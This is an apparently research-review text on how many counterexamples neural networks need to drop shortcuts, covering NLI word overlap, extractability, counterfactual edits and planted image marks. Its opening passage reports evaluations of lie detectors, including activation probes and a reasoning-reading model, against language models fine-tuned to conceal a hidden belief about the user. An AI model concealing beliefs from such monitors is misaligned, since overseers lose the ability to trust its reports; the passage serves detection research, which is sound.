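The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so it usually scored lies higher than honest answers. Part of the failure probably came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations.

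The causes of the drop differed between detectors. The Apollo probe already did badly when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, without fine-tuning it, so its problem was the kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same prompted behaviour, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its drop. The researchers had trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, so the drop didn't happen simply because the probes were fitted to a different model.

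The language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the suspect model's reasoning clearly mentioned the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

The researchers were so selective because a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex, and in neither case is it lying. When they reviewed seven families of existing models trained to hide something, they found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user in 23% of new tasks.

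The researchers checked their own models with tasks that depend on the hidden belief without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ends differently if the speaker is a woman. The models that hid the user's gender acted on their belief about it in 60% of these tasks in one version and 78% in another. This is better evidence of a belief than there was for the earlier models, but some answers labelled as lies may still not be lies, and a detector that classified them correctly would be marked wrong.

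## Word overlap in sentence pairs: how the number needed depends on the feature

Von Klinski and colleagues corrected their lie detector with a training set in which a third of the examples were forced wrong answers, but their experiment doesn't show whether a smaller share would have worked. Other researchers have varied the share in simpler language tasks. In some of their experiments the network needed no counterexamples, while in others even very large shares failed. The share needed depended mainly on how easily the network could detect the intended feature compared with the shortcut.

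### Shared words as a shortcut

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". Researchers often train such programs on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of 392,702 labelled sentence pairs.

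A program can get this example right without understanding it by answering yes whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. That rule fails on the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't imply it.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI learn to answer "yes", meaning the premise entails the hypothesis, whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They found 2,419 such pairs in the training data. The correct label was "yes" for 2,158 of them, about 90%, and the other 261 were counterexamples.

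Counterexamples make up one in ten of these pairs but only 0.07% of all the training examples, because the pairs are a tiny part of the collection. Of the 261 counterexamples, 133 are pairs such as "I don't care" and "I care", where only the premise contains a negation. A network can fit those with a second shortcut, that a "not" in the premise alone means a contradiction. Neither shortcut fits the other 128 pairs, which are about one in 3,000 of the training examples.

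To find out what networks had learned, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates, and the hypothesis always reuses words from the premise. The answer is "yes" for half the templates and "no" for the other half. Some templates test narrower versions of the shortcut, such as assuming that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. For instance, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but doesn't imply it.

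They tested four networks, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. BERT scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS it was nearly always right when the answer was "yes", but its accuracy was below 10% on most of the "no" templates, where guessing would give 50%. For example, it always answered "yes" on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

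Human errors followed a different pattern. Crowdworkers found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76% accuracy, but they were about equally accurate whichever answer was correct. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT failed despite having the relevant grammatical information. Other researchers had shown that its activations distinguish subjects from objects, so it could in principle have told who saw whom. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training pairs gave too little evidence of how this information affects the answer.

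### Adding thousands of counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, made from the same 30 templates as HANS but with different sentences. Half of them contradicted the shortcut, which raised the counterexample rate from 0.07% to about 3.6%. Trained on this larger set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment five times, each time excluding six templates from the added pairs and testing on those six. The table gives some of BERT's results on the excluded templates.

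| Sentence pair | Correct answer | Accuracy with MNLI alone | Accuracy with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | no | 0% | 100% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | no | 50% | 100% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | yes | 100% | 3% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | yes | 100% | 0% |

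BERT had probably not learned what "unless" means, even though the first two rows look like successful transfer. The third row shows that it also answered "no" when the clause began with "because". In the last row, BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "no". This rule fitted the added pairs because all the passive sentences in them had the answer "no".

Results were more encouraging on a separate dataset of sentences that compare two things, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", a construction that HANS doesn't contain. The added pairs improved BERT's accuracy greatly on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones.

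Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried much smaller numbers in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 examples, all made by swapping the subject and object of a sentence, and tested the network on other kinds of sentence pair from HANS.

| Sentence pair | Correct answer | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers heard the secretary resigned → The managers heard the secretary | no | 2% | 3% | 47% | 50% |
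| The managers near the scientist resigned → The scientist resigned | no | 12% | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| The authors called the judges near the doctor → The authors called the judges | yes | 100% | 100% | 75% | 79% |

Adding 405 examples, or 0.1% of the training set, visibly improved results on sentences of a different form. But tripling that number changed little, and some of the improvement came with more errors on pairs whose answer is "yes". The network probably learned, in part, to answer "no" more often.

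### Four kinds of training example

MNLI contains many overlapping cues, so it is hard to tell why a given number of counterexamples succeeds or fails. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) therefore reduces the problem to one intended feature and one shortcut. An example can contain both, either one alone, or neither, and its label is "yes" whenever the intended feature is present.

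In the first experiments, each example was a sequence of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The intended feature ranged from simple, such as the presence of the number 1, to more complex, such as the first and last numbers being equal.

Each training set had 200,000 sequences. At the start, half contained both features and half contained neither, so the shortcut predicted every label. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the sequences with ones that contained only the shortcut, labelled "no". They tested each network on 1,000 new sequences of each of the four kinds.

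### Measuring extractability

Lovering and colleagues expected the number of counterexamples needed to depend on extractability, meaning how easily a network can detect each feature. They measured extractability by description length, which counts both the errors and the effort of learning. Accuracy is a poor measure because a network may eventually detect two features equally well but need far more examples to learn one of them.

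Imagine sending someone a list of labels that record whether each example contains the feature. The receiver already has the examples. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, each larger than the last, and after every block both sides train the same network on the labels sent so far. The network's predictions then serve to compress the next block. If it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, that label costs only about 0.01 bits. At 50% it costs one bit, and at 1% it costs 6.6 bits. With blocks $B_1,\dots,B_K$, the total cost is

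$$|B_1|+\sum_{k=2}^{K}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in B_k}-\log_2 p_{k-1}(y\mid x),$$

where $p_{k-1}$ is the prediction of the network trained on the first $k-1$ blocks. The first block costs one bit per label, since there is nothing to learn from yet. If the network detects the feature after a few examples, nearly all the later labels are almost free and the total is small.

The table gives the totals for the four intended features. The shortcut took between 360 and 420 bits in every case.

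| Intended feature | Example | Description length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 2 4 11 1 4 | 290 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175,740 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242,200 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397,640 |

The last figure is larger than the number of labels, so the message encoded with the network's predictions was longer than the uncompressed labels. Lovering and colleagues explain that networks trained on the small early blocks overfitted and then made confident mistakes.

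When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect as the shortcut, a counterexample rate of 0.1% (200 of 200,000 sequences) removed all error. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training set contradicted the shortcut. Results for the other two features fell in between.

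The calculation with two weights represented the shortcut's advantage as a factor of 3. In these experiments, the description lengths of the shortcut and the hardest feature differ by a factor of about 1,000. The number of counterexamples needed to correct one shortcut is therefore a poor predictor of the number needed for another, even with the same network and the same amount of data.

### Counterexamples with only one of the features

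All the counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' training sets contained the shortcut without the intended feature. The opposite kind contains the intended feature without the shortcut. The table shows the answers that four possible rules give for each kind of example.

| Features present | Correct answer | Shortcut present | Intended feature present | Both present | At least one present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
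| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neither | no | no | no | no | no |
| Only the shortcut | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Only the intended feature | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Shortcut-only examples eliminate the shortcut rule, but they can't distinguish the right rule from "both present". A network that has learned "both present" will still reject positives that lack the shortcut. Examples with only the intended feature eliminate "both present" but not "at least one present". Both kinds of example are needed to eliminate all but the right one of these four rules.

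An earlier paper from the same group, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), tested both kinds of counterexample on the same number sequences. The researchers started with 200,000 sequences and added between 0 and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind, in every combination, training 1,191 networks. For most of the intended features, adding counterexamples of one kind affected accuracy on that kind about three to five times as much as accuracy on the opposite kind.

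The results differed for the hardest feature, which by their measurements was two equal neighbours rather than equal first and last numbers, so the ranking depends partly on how one measures difficulty. Shortcut-only examples didn't detectably improve accuracy on intended-only sequences, and intended-only examples slightly lowered accuracy on shortcut-only ones. Even with as many shortcut-only sequences as sequences with both features, the networks typically stopped relying on the number 2 without learning to rely on equal neighbours. Yet the same kind of network could detect equal neighbours with over 92% accuracy when trained only to do that.

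For this feature, the researchers also found that shortcut-only sequences could not substitute for intended-only ones. When the training set included no more than ten intended-only sequences, adding up to 100,000 shortcut-only ones did not change the error on intended-only tests.

When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 counterexamples containing only the intended feature, accuracy on that kind of sequence rose, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. They suggest that the networks were moving from "no 2 means no" towards "no 2 means yes", which is still a rule about the number 2. Accuracy on all four kinds of sequence improved together only with larger numbers of counterexamples. A team that tested its network only on the kind of counterexample it had added would have missed the lack of improvement on sequences with neither feature.

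In practice, one kind of example is often much easier to produce. For the word-overlap shortcut, a program can generate any number of pairs that share words but have the answer "no", while a person usually has to write a hypothesis that follows from the premise without sharing its words. MNLI already contains many pairs of this second kind, and BERT must have learned something from them, because a program that output "yes" only when the words overlapped would do badly on MNLI. BERT's problem was with pairs whose words did overlap.

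### Pretrained language models

Most language models are pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text before they are fine-tuned for a particular task. Pretraining could make the intended feature easier to extract and so reduce the number of counterexamples needed. Lovering and colleagues tested this with four pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, and a simpler network that used only pretrained word representations.

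The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one version, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was that grammatical sentences began with certain words, such as "often". There were 20 such pairs of features. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the counterexample rate again ranged from 0 to 50%.

For each pair of shortcut and intended feature, the researchers found the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly. They compared this rate with relative extractability, which is the description length of the shortcut divided by that of the intended feature. Models tended to need fewer counterexamples when this value was higher, meaning the intended feature was comparatively easy to detect. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for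 GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models often learned the right rule without counterexamples, even though the shortcut also predicted every training label. All four pretrained models learned each of the 20 intended features at some counterexample rate up to 50%.

This success is limited because the test didn't include sentences with only the intended feature, which the researchers found hard to generate for many of the grammatical patterns. A model that had learned to require both features would therefore have earned a perfect score. The rates may be too low for a team that needs its model to work when the shortcut feature is absent.

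Lovering and colleagues also point out that a correlation doesn't prove extractability causes the difference. A more direct test would change how easily a model can extract a feature, for instance by training it further on grammar, and then measure again how many counterexamples it needs.

Their explanation fits BERT's failure on HANS. In earlier work they cite, a probe identified who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, but word overlap between two sentences is probably much easier to detect. They did not measure the description lengths for that pair of features, so this remains a conjecture.

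### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks, each of which paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, sentences labelled "yes" had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while the other sentences had neither. They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 sentences in each training set with counterexamples, which meant none, 10, 30 or 100 sentences.

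Some of these counterexamples contained "the" without the right verb form, and others had the verb form without "the". The test sentences also contained only one of the two features, and they came from different templates, so a model could not pass by recognising a familiar sentence pattern.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexample rate at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | did not fully take over even at 1% |
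| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | around 0%, but not on every task |

A model pretrained on 30 billion words often needed no counterexamples, while one pretrained on 100 million words needed 30 to 100. The number also depended on the features. All the models tended to ignore sentence length but relied heavily on capital letters. When the shortcut was whether the sentence was in title case and the intended feature was the presence of an irregular past-tense verb, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on 1 million words never adopted the grammatical rule.

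Before these tests, Warstadt and colleagues checked whether each model could detect each feature when nothing competed with it. Most could, even with little pretraining. The exceptions were two grammatical features that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words detected poorly, and the researchers excluded those cases from the comparison. The extra billions of words therefore mainly made the models more likely to use grammar when a simpler rule also fitted, rather than teaching them to represent it.

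However, the models differed in more than the amount of text. The researchers chose the network size separately for each amount, and another team had pretrained the public RoBERTa on a wider range of sources. These differences may explain some of the public model's advantage.

Warstadt and colleagues also expect natural language inference to need more pretraining than their own tasks. Whether one sentence implies another depends on grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, while the grammatical features in their tasks were simple properties of a single sentence.

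### Reward instead of labels

Developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text and receives a reward for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 trained this way.

The model continued film reviews. It earned reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the intended feature was a rating of at least six. The shortcut was the word "review" after the rating.

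The share of counterexamples needed again rose as the intended feature became harder to extract. The easiest features needed none. A task that depended on the word "film" instead of "movie" needed 1%, or about 250 of the 24,576 prompts, and the rating task needed 5%. The hardest task, which depended on whether the number of spaces near the start was even or odd, needed 50%.

The last figure probably doesn't reflect real learning. Cruz and colleagues judged success by the reward on shortcut-only prompts, where the right response is always negative. At high rates on the hardest task, the reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, where the text should have been positive. The model may have learned to write negative text every time.

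Training also never included prompts with only the intended feature, and results on those prompts were mixed. On the rating task, reward on these prompts also rose as counterexamples became more common. It did not rise on most of the other tasks where the feature was hard to extract. The lack of increase would be expected if the model had learned "both present" or treated each kind of prompt as a separate case.

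### Newer models and datasets

The models in these counting experiments either date from 2019 or earlier or are small networks built for the purpose. Current language models have trained on far more text than RoBERTa did, so Warstadt and colleagues' trend suggests they should need fewer counterexamples. No one appears to have repeated the full range of rates on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and recent studies address narrower questions.

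Several papers show that models still rely on the word-overlap shortcut. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs that share words and have the answer "no". The paper's proposed method searches the training data for shortcuts, then trains the network while discounting what those shortcuts already predict. This raised accuracy on the same pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs, and lowered accuracy on MNLI by about one percentage point.

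*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned newer LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Its method, which adds guidance written in ordinary language to the training signal, improved their accuracy on HANS. Most of the improvement came on pairs whose answer is "no", where the shortcut fails, so the newer models also had room to improve on those pairs.

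New datasets can contain the same shortcut. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a collection of sentence pairs about Southeast Asian cultures, tested how well a program could do using word overlap alone. The program guessed "implies" for the highest overlap, "contradicts" for a middling amount and "neither" for the lowest. It scored 56.95 out of 100 on the unfiltered data and 39.66 on the hard version after filtering. Filtering the pairs made the shortcut less useful, which avoids having to correct a network later.

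Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested three larger models, versions of Llama 3 with 3 to 70 billion weights. They planted shortcuts in 10% or 90% of the training examples. One shortcut was an irrelevant date that appeared in the correct answers to questions about a passage but not in the incorrect ones. Another was that the answer to every affected arithmetic problem was between 1 and 5.

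The models often did worse when the shortcut was in 90% of the examples, though their accuracy rose slightly on some arithmetic tasks. Training on correct answers alone worked better for questions about a passage, while methods that compare a correct answer with an incorrect one worked better for arithmetic. The researchers saw signs that larger models resist shortcuts better but called the evidence inconclusive. They tested only two proportions of examples with the shortcut, so we can't tell from their results how many examples without it a model needs.

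## Hand-edited reviews and sentences: counterexamples of one kind

McCoy and colleagues could write templates against the word-overlap shortcut because they already knew about it. Hand-editing can produce counterexamples to shortcuts that nobody has identified. An editor takes a labelled text and changes as little as possible to make a different label correct. Anything the editor leaves unchanged, including any shortcut, then appears once with each label and no longer predicts either. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. It worked well on film reviews, but on sentence pairs the gains often disappeared, apparently because the editors kept making the same few kinds of change.

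### Editing film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The new text had to be coherent and free of unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The dataset has 2,440 reviews, each paired with an edited version, with 1,707 pairs for training.

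In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive label and "horror" a negative one. The editors had no reason to change either word, so in the combined data each appears about equally often with both labels. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and a linear word-frequency classifier on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
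|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Training only on edited reviews overcorrected, much as training only on counterexamples did for the two-weight classifier. The linear classifier learned the reversed associations and scored 58.3% on ordinary reviews. Training on an equal mix of ordinary and edited reviews worked well on both.

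In the last row, the same 1,700 edits make up only 8% of the training set. The linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews was 11 points lower than with the even mixture, while BERT's was only about one point lower.

The edits also helped on other kinds of text. BERT trained on the even mixture scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews. On Twitter posts the scores were 82.9% and 79.3%, and on Yelp reviews 89.4% and 85.3%.

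### No gain on sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edits for SNLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. Workers started with about 1,700 pairs and rewrote one sentence at a time to fit each of the other two labels, which produced a training set of 8,300 pairs.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on this set and, separately, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested both models on MNLI. Training on the edited set worked better than training on the 1,700 starting pairs alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

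An edited sentence repeats most of the original, so it adds little variety. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in each set and found about 70% as many in the edited one. They conclude that if editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

### Intended features that nobody edited

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that editing can make a classifier ignore words that matter. For example, if the premise is that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, an editor can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, as a shortcut would, and a classifier trained on such pairs learns to use only the verbs.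 It will miss the error if someone changes "two" to "three".

They make the argument precisely with a linear model. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each example has intended features $x_r$ and shortcut features $x_s$, which follow the label with some random noise:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

A complete edit flips the label and shifts $x_r$ by $-2y\mu_r$, to where the other class lies, but leaves $x_s$ unchanged. Across the originals and edits together, $x_s$ is then uncorrelated with the label, and a classifier fitted by least squares gives it zero weight. This is the ideal result, and achieving it doesn't require anyone to know what the shortcut is.

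Suppose the intended features fall into two groups, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and the editors change only the first. The second group, like the shortcut, stays the same when the label flips, so the data doesn't distinguish it from the shortcut, and it also gets zero weight.

Whether this is worse than having no edits depends on how much the editors covered. Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ have length 1 and the noise have variance 1, and let $m=\|\mu_{r1}\|^2$ be the edited share of the intended signal. The error is the mean squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, on test data where the shortcut is uninformative. Without edits it is $1/6$. With incomplete edits it is

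$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

which is larger than $1/6$ whenever $m$ is below one half. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their derivation leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited features, both of which follow the label. Including it lowers the threshold to 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, since edits that cover only a small part of the intended signal do more harm than good.

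Changing the training method can reduce the damage. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) show that the usual cross-entropy loss favours edited words, because changing their weights is the easiest way to separate an original from its edit. They add a second loss that pushes each text away from all texts with a different label, including unrelated ones that differ in many other words. This beat the earlier methods on three of four new datasets in each of two tasks, though some improvements were slight.

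### Accuracy on unseen types of edit

To test their explanation on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six types. Three are narrow: adding or removing a negation, changing a quantity, and deleting words. The others are inserting words, replacing single words and replacing short phrases. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type, and tested it on every type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Bold figures mark the type used in training.

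| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | **79.7%** | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | **79.3%** | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | **75.3%** | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

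Training on either word replacements or insertions improved accuracy by over four points on edits of the same type. On the five types not used in training, average accuracy was about five points lower with word replacements than with ordinary pairs, and about six points lower with insertions. The largest drop was on negation, where training on insertions lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 55.0%, although that test had only 80 examples. Phrase replacements did about as well as ordinary pairs on unseen types, probably because the category is broad enough to include other kinds of change.

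The harm largely disappeared in a larger training set. When Joshi and He put 700 edits of one type into a set of 7,000 pairs, accuracy on unseen types stayed close to the baseline or slightly above it. Training on insertions gave 77.3% accuracy on negation, the same as training on ordinary pairs. But the benefit on the trained type also shrank, to 3.6 points for word replacements and less than one point for insertions. The ordinary pairs presumably kept the model using the other intended features, as the old examples did when detectors adapted to a new image generator.

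Results were better on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types tested, by between 2 and 12 points. Negation edits were less useful, raising accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowering it by two or three points on word and phrase replacements.

### Dividing a fixed budget

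Joshi and He also kept the training set at 1,400 pairs, half of them edits, and varied the number of edit types. They began with insertions alone and added one type at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew, and with all the types included it exceeded the baseline of ordinary pairs. With six types, the 700 edits averaged fewer than 120 per type.

They reported only one order of adding the types, and it began with a type that had transferred badly, so some of the improvement may come from better types rather than more of them. Still, the result agrees with the linear model, in which editing each new feature restores its weight, which the classifier had set to zero.

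Buying more edits from the same source didn't have this effect. On SNLI, training on edited data beat training on ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off with edited data but kept rising with ordinary data. On BoolQ, adding more edits worsened results on a new dataset. The workers were probably writing more examples of the same types.

A team with money for 700 edits should therefore spread them over as many types as it can and mix them into a larger set of ordinary examples. Repeating one type makes sense only if the team expects that type to be the main one encountered in use. How many edits each type needs is unknown, because the experiment did not vary that number separately.

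A strong pretrained model may not need such edits. When BERT was trained on the edited SNLI data instead of ordinary pairs, its accuracy on MNLI barely changed (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa had pretrained on more text and may already have been using features that the editors didn't change.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

When editors often make the same kind of change, a model can learn to use it as a shortcut. For example, the easiest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to insert "not". In SNLI, hypotheses with a negation were already mostly contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased that share.

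On MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, RoBERTa scored 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis.

The edits also strengthened the association between shared words and the answer "yes". If a worker changes one word to make a hypothesis follow from its premise, the two sentences often share nearly all their words. The results don't show whether this made RoBERTa worse, because the model scored below 10% on the HANS pairs with the answer "no" regardless of its training data.

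Editing left traces in the film reviews too. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier could in principle use such traces to treat edited and original reviews separately, as the search engine's retriever seems to have done with machine-written passages.

### Finding the shortcut and editing it out

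The opposite kind of edit changes the shortcut and keeps the label. If the edit leaves the intended features alone, it can't make a classifier stop using them, but someone has to know what the shortcut is. *UNMASK*, whose effect on HANS came up earlier, automates the search for shortcuts.

A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a third checks the result. If the classifier is less confident in the label the pattern predicts after the rewrite, it was using the pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, the original label was still correct for 94.

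The search found ten patterns in MNLI. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although that pattern multiplied the odds of one label by ten. A team that wrote counterexamples for every association in its data would therefore spend some of its effort on associations the model doesn't use.

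*UNMASK* also tested the method on film reviews, where the patterns it found were mostly words of praise or criticism. Removing these words while keeping each review's verdict had no significant effect on BERT in any of 13 tests. This is the right result, since the classifier should use such words, but it is based on a single training run on each of two datasets.

On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the programs picked out six of eight demographic groups without group labels. Retraining BERT's final layer on data balanced with these programs raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier result of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The method can find a shortcut such as topic or writing style only if a short program can detect it.

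### Editing the input when the model is in use

Counterfactual edits can also help without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) rewrite each input once for every possible value of the shortcut, run the model on all the versions and average its predictions.

One of their tasks was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. In training, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women. Under the assumptions of their theory, the model's log-odds for "paralegal" are the sum of a term for the content of the biography and a constant for the gender:

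$$\operatorname{logit} p(x,s)=\operatorname{logit} f^*(x)+\lambda(s).$$

Here $f^*(x)$ is the probability based on content alone. If it is 80%, the model gives about 17% for a man's biography and 99% for a woman's, which average to 58%. This average is too close to 50%, but it is the same for both genders. It always rises with $f^*(x)$, so it ranks biographies as well as the ideal predictor does and has the same AUROC.

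In the other task, the model judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the shortcut was a sentence stating the user's opinion. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on each task and tested them on data with the association reversed. The table gives average AUROCs for models trained to predict only the label and for models trained to predict the input text as well.

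| Method | Maths, label only | Occupation, label only | Maths, all text | Occupation, all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| The same models, averaging over edits | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Balanced training data | 0.791 | 0.945 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Averaging over edits worked about as well as fine-tuning on balanced data in three of the four columns. Balanced data did clearly better in the fourth, mathematics with label-only training. The models trained on skewed data may have learned less about checking solutions, because the user's opinion already predicted most of the labels. Editing the input can cancel the shortcut's influence on a prediction, but it can't make the model use an intended feature it never learned.

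The models still contain the shortcut, so every input needs the edits, and a model whose shortcut has three possible values has to run three times per input. The team must also know the shortcut and all its values in advance. Matton and colleagues suggest combining their method with one that discovers shortcuts.

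## Backgrounds and planted marks in images: repair after training

Further training could remove a shortcut permanently, which editing the inputs can't do. How well this works depends largely on what the new training images contain. In one experiment with image classifiers, about 25 counterexamples removed most of a network's reliance on a planted mark. In another, training on 2,500 images without the planted mark left most of the reliance in place.

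### Learning a shortcut from three images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, asked how few images can teach a network a shortcut. They used three standard collections of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothes, and ten kinds of vehicle and animal), each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They picked one class, such as "zero", and added a fixed pattern to between one and several thousand of its images. No other image contained the pattern.

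After training, the researchers added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the network's probability for the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest pattern, random noise over the whole picture, one to three marked training images were enough to raise the count significantly in all three collections. Small patterns needed more. The more a pattern changed the pixels, the more easily networks learned it, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Simple networks that treat every pixel separately learned a small corner mark from fewer than 100 images, while two deeper kinds of image network hardly learned it.

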